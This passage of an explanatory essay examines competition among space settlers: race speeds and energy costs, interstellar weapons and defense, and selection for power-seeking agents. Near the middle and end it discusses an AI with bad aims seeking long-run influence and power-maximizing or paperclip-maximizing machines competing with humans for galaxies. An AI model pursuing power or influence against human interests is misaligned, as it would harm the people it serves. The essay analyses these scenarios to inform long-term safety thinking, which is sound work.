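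If a settler could own an oasis before reaching it, arriving early would bring no advantage. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light. A warning can barely outrun such a seed, and a police ship would have to fly faster than the seed.

Rights might hold in some places and not in others. In March 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked Hanson on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed would apply only along the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said it would take a model to find out. The answer could matter a great deal, because in a spherical region with a radius of 100 light-years, a border zone one light-year deep contains only 3% of the volume.

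The number of generations matters because selection works slowly. Hanson's seeds hop much farther than the distance between neighboring oases, but each hop is still short compared with the whole region, so a lineage makes a great many hops. A lineage 1% faster than its rivals is a full hop ahead after 100 hops, but after two hops it leads by only 2% of a hop, which luck could easily erase.

In earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg outlined a plan to settle space in only two stages. A civilization uses a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every galaxy it can reach, and each probe's copies then spread to the stars of that galaxy. With so few stages, selection would have little time to change the settlers.

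The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, which is one reason to make more stops. Sandberg reports calculations in which a probe launched once at half the speed of light can never travel more than 1.24 billion parsecs, or about 4 billion light-years. If it stops to speed up again every billion years, it gets 86% farther and can reach more than six times the volume. Each stop uses few resources because it needs to relaunch only one probe. The stops would probably add dozens of generations, still far fewer than in a wave that moves from star to star.

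A rival might also beat the two-stage plan by multiplying in flight. A probe that lands at one edge of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide needs at least 100,000 more years to reach the other. A rival that gathered matter and copied itself on the way could land all over the galaxy at once, and might win most of it despite setting out thousands of years later. It's unclear whether this would work, because the rival would have to accelerate everything it gathered to its own speed.

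### The energy cost of speed

Under relativity, a ship's kinetic energy per unit of mass is (γ − 1)c², where c is the speed of light and

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At 0.9c, γ is 2.29, and at 0.99c it is 7.09. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c raises the speed by a tenth but takes about 4.7 times as much energy (6.09/1.29). The table expresses the energy as the mass that settlers would have to convert entirely into energy for each kilogram of ship. The last column shows how long after light the ship would arrive on a trip of a million light-years.

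| Speed | γ | Mass converted per kilogram of ship | Arrives after light by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.15 | 0.15 kg | 1,000,000 years |
| 0.9c | 2.29 | 1.29 kg | 111,000 years |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 6.09 kg | 10,100 years |
| 0.999c | 22.4 | 21.4 kg | 1,000 years |
| 0.9999c | 70.7 | 69.7 kg | 100 years |

Near light speed, each extra nine in a ship's speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed, takes more than three times as much energy as the one before and saves about a tenth as many years. This shrinking gain doesn't by itself stop a race, because a ship that arrives one year before its rival wins as surely as one that arrives 10,000 years before.

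Having to stop at the destination further increases the energy needed to travel at high speed. By Sandberg's formula, a ship that brakes with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, must set out with 4.4 times the mass of its payload at 0.9c and 14 times at 0.99c. Including the braking fuel, the energy needed for each kilogram delivered rises about fifteenfold between those two speeds. A ship braking with a fusion rocket would need over four billion kilograms to deliver one kilogram at 0.99c. Ships might avoid carrying much of this fuel by braking with a magnetic sail or by letting the expansion of the universe slow them down.

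Sandberg also estimates how dust and gas between the stars would damage a fast ship. At 0.99c, a dust grain weighing 2.5 micrograms strikes with the energy of about a third of a ton of TNT, enough to break every chemical bond in 20 kilograms of diamond. The actual damage would be concentrated nearer the impact, and heavier ships survive better. Gas also heats the ship. Sandberg estimates that a cube one meter across reaches the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor (γ) of about 12, and a rod one meter long with a cross-section of one square centimeter at about 96. Unless engineers can build with something tougher than ordinary molecules, all racers eventually reach similar top speeds, and using more fuel stops helping.

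### Races between prepared rivals

Sandberg then considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time with the same technology. If each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins everything, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets and use its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could send faster probes to just a few targets, but the richer one could do the same if it found out. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and unpredictable strategies to matter.

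He also finds that a racer can gain by gathering resources nearby before trying for distant targets. In his example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies to a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83c and takes 240 years. Its rival, limited to 0.55c, would need 361 years. But if the rival first spends some years collecting material from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. This works only because the richer group has not claimed those stars itself. The rival must collect for at least 7 years to win, but more than 40 gives the other group too long a head start.

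Gaining speed this way takes few resources compared with the space it wins. By Sandberg's formula, one solar system's worth of mass could send 54,000 tonnes of probes at a γ of 3.7 toward each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (He prints a tenth of this figure, apparently by mistake.) At a γ of 100 million, even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes a hazard. If a probe could survive that speed, settlers would have to harvest a volume 100 million times larger than for a γ of 2. Since one solar system is enough for a γ of 2, they would need at most 100 million systems, or about 1% of the stars in a galaxy.

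Sandberg concludes that settlers would use only a very small share of the resources they can reach to power the speed of their expansion. He names two situations in which it could be rational to use far more. A route may be so dangerous that settlers have to send vast numbers of probes for one to survive. Or rivals may all have reached top speed, so that each can improve its odds of winning only by sending more probes.

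He also warns that the race may do harm even if it uses few resources. Computing should take far less energy once the universe is colder, so resources saved for the distant future could be worth up to 10³⁰ times as much as the same resources used today. If a conflict leads settlers to use up their stars early, even for purposes they value, they could therefore lose much more than they used in the race.

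A single world order on Earth might not end the race, because other civilizations may be expanding toward the same galaxies. If they are common enough that we would meet them, Sandberg's calculations suggest aiming for a middle distance, where there is much to claim and others have probably not yet arrived.

### Settlers who mean to stop

Suppose two groups race to claim galaxies, one that wants only to spread and another that wants to fill its stars with people living good lives. The second group can fly as fast as the first if it puts off its own aims until the race is over, carrying only instructions for what to do afterwards. If these instructions slow its ships by one part in a trillion, it falls about four days behind over 10 billion light-years, much less than the likely effects of chance. Even that delay would eventually decide an endless race, but the expansion of the universe limits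 how far anyone can go. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact. When no galaxies are left to claim, the second group has no reason to burn more fuel and can turn to its own purposes, probably with about half of the territory.

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, an essay about AI, proposes a general form of this reasoning, which assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain long-run influence, humans have a similar one available. If such an AI held 1% of the world's resources and humans held 99%, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, and could expect to end up with 99% of the influence. The essay takes this argument from Jessica Taylor's work on games in which the total to be shared is fixed.

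When fuel is part of the prize, burning it in the race shrinks the total. A group that copies a wasteful rival may keep its share, but it adds to the waste. It may also have less reason than its rival to compete hard. Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 to each of two groups. One wants good lives and considers the galaxy half as valuable in the other's hands as in its own, so only 50 depends on who wins. The other wants only to spread and sees no value in its rival's success, so the whole 100 is at stake. In a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of 1, the first group spends about 11, the second spends about 22, and the first gets a third of the galaxy. The first group could win half by matching its rival's spending, but it prefers to burn less.

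The plan also requires every colony to keep racing for billions of years and then stop. Whether settlers would still want to stop depends on how the race changes their values.

### How much would burn

When probes work like lottery tickets, the race resembles the contests between armed rivals. Suppose two powers each hold half of one galaxy and compete for another of equal size. All probes fly at top speed, and each has the same chance of landing first. Each power then does best to burn a quarter of a galaxy's resources on probes, so together they burn half a galaxy's resources, or 25% of the total in both galaxies. If ten equal powers divide the first galaxy, they burn nine-tenths of a galaxy's resources, or 45% of the total.

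The share lost shrinks when the prize is much larger than what the rivals start with. If two powers with half a galaxy each compete for a thousand galaxies, the contest formula implies that each would spend 250. They can't, so they spend everything they have, which is only 0.1% of the total.

A race for a large prize therefore causes heavy losses only if the winners burn their winnings in the next round. In the worst case, settlement spreads outward from one place in equal hops, and at each stage settlers burn everything behind the frontier to make the next hop. They stop when there is nothing left to claim, so only the outermost shell survives. With k hops, the share burned is ((k − 1)/k)³, which is 12.5% for two hops, 73% for ten and 97% for a hundred.

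Settlers may not be able to burn places that thoroughly. Planets and smaller bodies make up only about 0.13% of our solar system's mass. Sandberg and Armstrong estimate that settlers would need 40 years to start using a new system, and in that time the Sun gives off only four billionths of its lifetime's light. The table uses these figures for settlers who cannot quickly turn a star's mass into energy.

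| Assumptions | Share of resources burned |
|---|---|
| Direct launches to all reachable stars, powered by one solar system | 1 part in 10²² |
| The same, using up a whole galaxy of 10¹⁰ stars first | 1 part in a trillion |
| 100 hops, burning only 40 years of each star's light | 4 parts in a billion |
| 100 hops, burning only planets and smaller bodies | 0.13% |
| Two powers gambling for 1,000 galaxies from one | 0.1% |
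| Two powers gambling for a galaxy as large as their own | 25% |
| Ten powers gambling for a galaxy as large as their own | 45% |
| 10 hops, burning everything | 73% |
| 100 hops, burning everything | 97% |

The results for 100 hops depend heavily on whether settlers can use up a whole star quickly. Sandberg assumes that a mature civilization can freely convert mass into energy, which would make the worst cases possible wherever settlement advances through many short hops. But such a civilization could also launch directly to distant galaxies, so it would have little reason to use up stars along the way. The small figures therefore seem more likely for speed alone. The gambling rows are harder to dismiss because they require neither short hops nor a change in anyone's values. They do assume that doubling the number of probes doubles the chance of landing first. If a few probes nearly always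 arrive together, and settlers have an accepted way to break ties, sending more would gain little.

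## What it costs to defend a settled star system

A power that reaches an empty star first must then defend it, and few people have worked out what that would take. The most detailed attempt is Beren Millidge's November 2025 essay, on which Wiblin based his talk. It imagines war between two neighboring galaxies, each with a technologically mature civilization that uses all its galaxy's energy. Neither can exceed the speed of light. The same physics is much less reassuring for a settler whose nearest rival lives ten light-years away.

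### Three ways to attack

The first weapon is a laser. Collectors around a great many stars could pool their output into a beam of 10³⁵ watts and aim it at a planet in the next galaxy. Wiblin says the beam would destroy the Earth in a few microseconds, but if that takes 10³² joules, as he estimates, the beam would need about a millisecond. The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

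An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam can still hit stars, planets and anything that orbits them on a regular path, but it will almost certainly miss a habitat that has changed course in the meantime.

The second weapon is a solid projectile flying at nine-tenths of the speed of light or more. The collision does the damage, so it needs no explosive. Unlike a beam, it can carry sensors and small engines, survey the target galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, and steer into a single habitat.

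A defender can push an incoming projectile aside with far less energy than the attacker used to launch it. Launching a projectile at 0.9c takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules per kilogram. If the defender's lasers start pushing it from the side one light-day from a habitat, it has about 27 hours left to fly, and a sideways speed of about one meter per second is enough to make it miss by 100 kilometers. Light pressure can supply that speed with about 700 million joules per kilogram, less than a hundred-millionth of the launch energy.

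A real projectile would steer back toward its target. If it carries enough fuel to cancel a push of one kilometer per second, the defender needs a thousand times as much energy to deflect it, and a hundred times more than that if only 1% of the laser light hits the projectile. Even then, the attacker uses about 1,600 times as much energy as the defender.

That ratio covers the shots but not the lasers, which have to stand ready for as long as anyone might attack. If the defenders don't detect the projectile until it is one light-minute away, they need only about 2.5 times as much energy, but they have to deliver it in 67 seconds instead of 27 hours, so the lasers must be about 3,600 times as powerful. Late detection therefore makes the lasers far more expensive to build, even if nobody ever fires them.

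The third weapon, an invasion fleet, is the weakest. It has to slow down on arrival, and Wiblin points out that its braking exhaust would reveal its position to the defender for thousands of years. The ships would also be complicated and fragile, with supply lines millions of light-years long, while the defender's factories would all be close by. He thinks fleets could matter only late in a war, once lasers and projectiles had nearly defeated the defender.

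### Warning time

A projectile flying at b times the speed of light takes L/b years to cover L light-years. Light from its launch covers the same distance in L years. The longest warning a defender can have is the difference,

L × (1/b − 1).

Defenders would have about 280,000 years of warning of an attack launched from Andromeda at 0.9c (Wiblin gives 250,000). At the same speed, they would have 1.1 years of warning of an attack from a star 10 light-years away. The table compares three distances, the last roughly equal to the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

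| | Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | A star 10 light-years away | Same planetary system (4 light-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a projectile at 0.9c | 280,000 years | 1.1 years | 27 minutes |
| Warning of a projectile at 0.99c | 25,000 years | 37 days | 2.4 minutes |
| Laser width needed for a spot 300 km in radius | 96 million km | 385 km | 18 m |
| Age of the attacker's information when the beam lands | 5 million years | 20 years | 8 hours |
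| How far a 1 m/s change of course moves the target in that time | 160 billion km | 630,000 km | 29 km |

These warning times apply only if the defender sees the launch. If it first notices the projectile one light-year out, it has 41 days of warning at 0.9c and less than 4 at 0.99c, however far the projectile has come. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes the attacker less than five times the energy and cuts the warning to an eleventh.

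In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, also with Wiblin, Sandberg likewise concludes that whether attack or defense has the advantage depends on scale. Distance protects people who spread out, and at the largest scales the expansion of the universe carries possible enemies apart. In Earth orbit everything is close and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. He is unsure about war between neighboring stars, because a civilization that learns to travel well between stars also makes each one easier to reach. Millidge thinks defense keeps only a small advantage at that distance.

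### Aiming at a moving target

The laser rows of the table come from a standard formula in optics. A beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is about

1.22 × λ × L/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror or array of emitters. With light of one micrometer, a spot 300 kilometers in radius in Andromeda requires a D of nearly 10¹¹ meters, about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Emitters scattered over that distance would have to keep their waves in step to within a fraction of a micrometer. Wiblin says he knows of no engineering limit that clearly rules such a weapon out, though he isn't certain that anyone could build it.

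A much smaller array would still destroy a planet. One 5,000 kilometers wide would spread its beam over a spot nearly 6 million kilometers in radius, so only about a millionth of the energy would hit the Earth. With a 10³⁵-watt beam, that fraction would be enough to destroy the planet in about a quarter of an hour.

Beams at this distance fail against moving targets. If a habitat changes its speed by one meter per second just after emitting the light that the attacker will use to aim, it could be anywhere in a disc 160 billion kilometers in radius by the time the beam arrives. An attacker that swept one 300-kilometer spot every second would need about 9 billion years to cover that disc.

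A rival 10 light-years away needs 51 days. The disc is 630,000 kilometers in radius, which is only about 4 million spots, and a laser with the output of one Sun-like star has more than enough power to destroy a habitat in a second. Within one planetary system, the habitat would still be inside the first spot. (These figures leave out gravity, which bends the habitat's path without changing the general picture.)

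Because a laser gives no warning, the habitats have to keep changing course in peacetime too. A rocket whose exhaust leaves at 10,000 kilometers per second uses very little propellant to change speed by one meter per second. Doing this once every 5 million years, to avoid lasers fired from Andromeda, would use up 0.002% of a habitat's mass in a billion years. Doing it every 20 years, to avoid lasers fired by a neighbor 10 light-years away, would use up 0.5% in a million years and more than 99% in a billion.

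Habitats could avoid most of that loss by pushing against each other with beams or by throwing masses back and forth. But the difference between the two cases is large, and it comes entirely from distance, because a habitat has to move more often to be safe when its rival is nearer.

### A bill with few prices

Wiblin gives no numbers for any of the defenses he recommends. The last column of the table shows what they might involve for a single star like the Sun. The examples are deliberately simple, and several could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

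| Item | Wiblin's estimate | Scale in a simple example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing collectors around the star with scattered habitats | "somewhat less energy efficient" | Lifting the gas out takes under 0.1% of the energy it can yield |
| Keeping the habitats moving | None | 0.5% of their mass per million years, with a rival 10 light-years away |
| Sensor network | "very affordable" | 0.002% of the mass of the asteroid belt |
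| Dust screen | None | A fifth of the Earth's mass |
| Hidden force for retaliation | None | 0.3% of output, if it resembles American nuclear forces |
| Search for hidden probes | "really doable" | Inspecting 1,000 comets a second |

Scattering the habitats may not waste energy. A star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen during its long, stable phase. Habitats that extracted the hydrogen and fused it in their own reactors could eventually use nearly all of it. However, they would have to build the reactors, while a collector around a star uses fusion that is already happening.

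The sensor figure is based on a sphere of stations one light-year from the star, each weighing a thousand tonnes and watching an area as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That takes 50 billion stations. They use little material at any one time, but if each lasted a thousand years and nobody recycled the old ones, replacing them for a billion years would use up the mass of about 20 asteroid belts.

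The dust screen is more expensive because it has to fill the gaps between the sensors. If the defender spread one gram of dust over every square kilometer of the same sphere, a projectile with a front one meter square would meet a microgram of dust on average. At 0.9c, a one-microgram grain strikes with the energy of about 28 kilograms of TNT, which would probably reveal the projectile and might damage it. A needle with a front of one square centimeter would get through without hitting a grain 9,999 times out of 10,000. Screening only the likeliest hundredth of the sky would cut the cost to a hundredth, and a screen closer in would need far less dust but give less warning.

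The American figure is a poor guide to the cost of the retaliatory force because it covers missiles aimed at known cities. A force meant to survive a surprise attack in space would have to stay cold, dark and dispersed for millions of years, and someone would have to check that it still worked without revealing its location. Its size would depend on how well the rival had dispersed its habitats, because a threat to bombard them is a weak deterrent if the bombardment would miss.

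Searching for probes might be the hardest part of the defense to do with few resources. Wiblin calls small self-replicating machines the attacker's ideal, because once established they could strike from inside the defender's territory. Suppose a probe weighing one tonne lands on a remote comet and doubles its mass every year. In 30 years it weighs a billion tonnes. To find it before then, a defender has to inspect every possible hiding place at least once in 30 years. The cloud of comets around the Sun may contain a trillion bodies a kilometer or more across, so the defender would have to inspect about a thousand every second. The search never ends, and its size depends on how many places there are to hide rather than on how much there is to protect. Watching for waste heat from a distance might take far fewer resources, unless the probes could grow slowly enough to stay cold.

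A peaceful civilization would still pay for some of the telescopes and lasers, but not for a dust screen, a hidden arsenal or habitats that keep changing course.

### Giving up the best machines

An owner can keep a star system with few resources and still lose much of its value if the most productive things to build there are easy to hit. The best sources of energy, for example, may be very large structures, which can't dodge attacks. This possibility is probably the strongest objection to the idea that defense would take only a small share of resources.

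In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg describes his favorite power plant, which would drop waste matter into a disk around a black hole and collect the radiation it gives off. A rapidly spinning black hole could turn almost 40% of the matter's mass into energy, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7%. A power that relied on fusion because it was afraid to build around black holes would get less than 2% of the energy it could have had. In that extreme case, L, the share of resources lost to rivalry, would be 98%, even with no war and hardly any spending on weapons.

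A sensible owner could build a power plant, beam the power to scattered habitats, and treat the plant as expendable. If an attack destroyed it once in a million years and rebuilding took a thousand years, the owner would lose 0.1% of the plant's output. The loss becomes serious only if attacks are frequent or the plant takes a very long time to pay for itself. A distant rival would probably have no reason to attack most of the time, because it gains nothing by destroying the plant. But a rival that could destroy it with few resources might extort payment by threatening to do so.

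Spreading out might harm computing more than energy. A mind or a city in one place can send a message across itself in a fraction of a second, but if its parts are a light-year apart, a question and its answer take two years. Civilizations that want large, fast minds would lose a lot from this delay, while those that care about slow, separate lives would lose almost nothing. Nobody has estimated the size of the loss, partly because nobody knows how much a mature civilization would care about speed.

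### Settlements that share a sun

Within one planetary system, the physics supports the darker view of space in *Dark Skies* (2020), in which the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make humanity less likely to survive. According to a review by the engineer Kenneth Roy, one of the book's main points is that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one toward it. Deudney expects settlements to quarrel like the city-states of ancient Greece, with much deadlier weapons. He argues that distance would not protect them, because their weapons would be powerful enough to overwhelm such small territories anyway.

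Asteroids are a poor example of the threats a star system must defend against. According to a rebuttal in The Space Review, four of Deudney's six threats involve deliberate asteroid attacks, although nuclear bombs are far better weapons. An asteroid moving at 20 kilometers per second takes about three months to cover the distance from the Sun to the Earth, and it is visible the whole way.

Fast ships are a better one. Roy, who disagrees with much of the book, warns that a vehicle the size of a space shuttle moving at a tenth of the speed of light would be a "planet killer". That is an exaggeration, because 100 tonnes at that speed carries the energy of about 11 billion tons of TNT, thousands of times less than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. It would still be an appalling weapon, and every civilization that travels between stars at such speeds would have many of them.

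Security in Deudney's settlements would also restrict residents' freedom, a burden that doesn't appear in any military budget. A habitat is a sealed shell that one person could puncture, so its government has a strong reason to watch everyone inside. Roy reports Deudney arguing that some settlements might have to become tiny totalitarian states. Building habitats with many sealed compartments and spare systems would reduce the need for surveillance, but would take up some of the same resources.

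Such a standoff might not last. Sandberg suspects that several warring parties would find it hard to share a single solar system. If he is right, rivals who share a sun would either make a firm peace or end up under one power, and the high cost of guarding against a neighbor a few light-hours away would be temporary. The Bayesian Investor, a self-declared opponent, complains in the review *Dark Skies* (2023) that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that staying close to home would turn out better.

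### Rivals who don't want a profit

Millidge's conclusion that war wouldn't be worthwhile assumes equal civilizations that care about gain. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that neither condition is likely to hold among space colonies. *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, a 2018 post on the philosopher John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, lays out the argument. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people without a common power over them fall into a war of all against all. Torres thinks no such power could govern the stars because colonies would evolve into different species with different minds, the distances would make common institutions nearly impossible, and the weapons would be so destructive that deterrence would be hard to maintain.

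Some possible colonists believe that preventing suffering is all that matters, and might want to destroy every creature that can suffer. Sandberg, too, says that such people would make very bad neighbors.

Defense can take far more resources against a rival that wants to destroy the system than against one that wants to profit from it. In the shield model from earlier, a defender whose advantage k is 1,000 has to spend only 0.1% of what it owns to deter a rival out for profit, however rich the rival is, because the prize is no bigger for a rich attacker. An attacker that wants destruction will spend everything it has. To hold an equally rich one to a 1% chance of success, the same defender must spend about 10% of its resources, and against one ten times as rich, it must spend 99%. Threatening to use up the system rather than surrender it might deter a conqueror, but not an enemy that wants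 the system ruined.

Wiblin thinks such a campaign would be unwise even for fanatics. The war would be visible across the universe and might bring in third parties, and an attacker that only wanted its neighbor to stop doing something could probably achieve that with fewer resources by bargaining. Torres would doubt that bargaining would work. In passages reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), Torres argues that diverging species would find it harder and harder to understand each other's motives and decisions.

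Danaher draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about, and he sees no reason to care what neighbors 200 light-years away are doing. In a reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Cirkovic, 2018), the cosmologist Milan Ćirković calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Danaher is right about resources. But a projectile launched from 200 light-years away could arrive 22 years after the defenders see the first sign of its launch, and ignoring the neighbors is safe only if they do the same. Defenders would have to decide how much to spend on the chance that one neighbor in a thousand is a fanatic, which is hard to ignore when there are many neighbors.

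### Weapons that no shield stops

Some attacks might not need to get past a defense because they would set off a chain reaction that spreads by itself. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. According to the simplest extension of current physics, empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a large enough disturbance in one place could tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including the power that started it.

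*Vacuum Decay*, a survey of 20 physicists, found no agreement on whether this can happen. On average, they gave a 46% chance that our vacuum is unstable in this way and, if it is, a 19% chance that some technology, however advanced, could reliably trigger the decay. Eleven of the 20 put the second chance at zero, several because the violent early universe would already have triggered the decay, while five put it at 90% or more. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9%, but that figure hides wide disagreement. The sample is also small, and about four in five of the physicists who received the survey didn't answer.

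Sandberg points out that even this weapon has a limited reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than the damage can spread. Within that range, no shield, screen or dispersal would help, so the shield model doesn't apply. Any sufficiently advanced power could use the weapon, and the only protection would be to make sure that nobody within reach ever built it. A power that wanted that assurance would have to inspect its neighbors' laboratories as well as guard its own borders.

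## Selection for agents that put power first

Some losses from rivalry would never appear in a budget. Groups that spend less on art, leisure or care for the weak can put more into growth and security, so over a long time they may come to hold most resources, even if no group attacks another. The resources would still exist, but they would serve purposes that few people would have chosen at the start.

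### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's 2004 essay describes a future in which people can copy human minds into computers. In one scenario, the copies hire out parts of their own thinking. A copy buys arithmetic from a specialist, then language, then decisions about its own life. More efficient rivals outcompete copies that do all their own thinking. The result could be a rich and sophisticated economy with no conscious being to enjoy it. In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious, but those that do endless repetitive work compete best, and humor, love and games die out.

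Bostrom thinks the present is a poor guide to whether this could happen. People today don't try to have as many descendants as possible (few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can), because their desires evolved in older conditions. Human reproduction is also slow. Copied minds might double in number within days, and selection would then adapt their desires to new conditions much more easily.

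Art and play might survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt this. Minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could probably confirm a mind's abilities using fewer resources than a performance would. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when the Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

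He argues only that nobody has good reason to be confident that evolution will keep producing things worth having, and he doesn't predict either scenario. He also points out that "outcompeted" could mean that the agents who care about art and friendship die out, or that they survive in undiminished numbers but hold an ever smaller share of the world.

### What consuming a tenth does

A small example shows how a share can shrink without any loss of wealth. Two lineages start out equal, and each could grow at 2% a year. One puts everything back into growth. The other consumes a tenth of its growth on things it enjoys, so it grows at 1.8%. After 1,000 years the first is larger by a factor of

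e^((0.02 − 0.018) × 1,000) = e² ≈ 7.4.

The second lineage's share has fallen from half to about 12%, and after another 1,000 years it is below 2%.

Yet the second lineage is about 66 million times richer than when it began, and it has enjoyed its tenth all along. It loses something only if the two lineages draw on a limited stock. Suppose the territory they share can hold a billion times what each lineage started with. The territory fills up after about 1,030 years, when the slower lineage holds 11%. If everyone's holdings are then fixed and safe, the slower lineage can spend its whole income on music and still keep its 11% for as long as the peace lasts.

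The speed of light limits how long growth of this kind can go on. At 2% a year, a civilization that started with one star would need all 10²² stars in the reachable universe after about 2,500 years, but its ships would take billions of years to reach them. For most of that time, a lineage's expansion depends on how fast its ships fly and how soon they leave. The share of income that a settled star's owners consume doesn't affect the speed of ships that left long ago, so selection in space should work mainly at the frontier.

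### The frontier and the land behind it

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes life near the leading edge of settlement a million years from now. The chapter builds on his 1998 model of settlers racing from star to star. He assumes here that occupied places take few resources to defend against conquest, though he allows that long-range weapons might destroy them.

In his account, selection continues at the frontier even when defense takes few resources. Settlers who spent heavily on luxuries have fallen behind, so the colonies there all follow nearly the same strategy, which is as wasteful as in the 1998 model.

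Hanson expects more variety behind the frontier. A few colonists may drop out of the race and settle. Even if they are rare, they can refill the abandoned places around them, and those who stop earliest can claim the most. Competition for the frontier works only weakly against leaving anyone behind, so Hanson thinks the habits of those who stay could be fairly arbitrary. Because the first occupants can repel invaders indefinitely, those habits would shape the region for a long time.

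Nearly all settled space eventually lies behind the frontier. Strong defense could protect many ways of life there, including ones that would never win a race to settle new space, though the people living them would still descend from settlers who had won such a race.

Besides the conditions of the 1998 model, such as settlers with varied values, Hanson's argument requires that nobody enforce a common policy during a critical period. While the region around Earth is still growing fast, it can overrun settlers who break the rules. Once its growth slows and the rule-breakers are far enough away, it can't catch them. He thinks there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions describe at least 5% of our descendants. He neither praises nor condemns the result, and thinks frontier colonists could still find value and happiness.

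### Assadi's three brakes

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations were larger and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. On this reading of the evidence, which Assadi calls plausible, farming spread because of competition between communities.

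Modern countries seem to have more freedom. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. He suspects this freedom is temporary. Incomes are now far above what people need to survive, and technology changes too quickly for selection to favor the institutions best suited to any one stage. Once technology stops improving, incomes may stop rising, and selection will have enough time to favor the best-suited institutions.

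Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Independent powers could achieve the same by strong coordination.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each power ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them.

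If an evolutionary future is certain without world government, strong coordination, or a strong defensive advantage, then its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone puts the chance of no world government at 70%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60%, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if the other two are missing at 30%. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 13%. These inputs are invented, since Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

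The third number needs care because Assadi's condition is stronger than being able to hold one's own territory. It requires that a power can ignore its competitors without losing its say over the future. If being able to defend territory with few resources turned out to do nothing against selection, the third factor would no longer apply and the minimum would rise to 42%.

### Where agreement works and where it fails

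In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether good values can survive competition, and he treats this as separate from the question of whether human workers can. He is confident that machines will eventually do almost every job better than humans. But human values could in principle still direct that work, just as a guard's work serves the values of a parent who hires the guard to protect the children.

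He then separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is the familiar rivalry that leaves everyone worse off and that a treaty could end. Suppose two rivals each want a galaxy's resources, and both burn part of it to fly faster. If this uses up 30% of the galaxy and neither gets ahead, each ends up with 35% instead of 50%.

The other problem is that agents with good values might have a built-in disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the opposing claim, that they have none, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof in game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy, and an extra mark never hurts. In Carlsmith's version, someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness competes with a machine that wants to fill it with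 paperclips, and both can follow the same plan until the end.

Power-maximizing agents break the symmetry. Carlsmith calls them "locusts", though in the discussion afterwards he regretted the label and suggested "power maximizer". Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Its rivals, including the paperclip machine, would not want to copy that, because they need the galaxy for other things. In the example above, the paperclip machine would give up almost 15% of the galaxy for a treaty against the burning, but the power-maximizing agent wants to burn it.

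Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent counts as a loss even when it wins. Good agents may need to protect fragile human bodies, or spend resources on making sure their descendants share their values. Some bad values may be easier to spread by persuasion, and agents that never stop to reflect may move faster. Competition may also steadily favor agents that come to want power for its own sake over those that want it as a means.

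A listener objected that bad agents could have these handicaps too. Carlsmith agreed that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", since he can search through every possible set of values for one that beats yours, and the rivals that actually arise might not include it. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, because a shark beats a gorilla in water but not on land. If they can't, selection might preserve several kinds of agent instead of converging on one.

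Where the assumption fails, Carlsmith sees no remedy except preventing such agents from arising or growing too powerful, and he finds the control this would require frightening. Bostrom considers prevention alone hopeless, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply, and stopping new variants from appearing might require a society in which nobody experiments. He prefers to change the incentives, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidizing minds that keep those functions.

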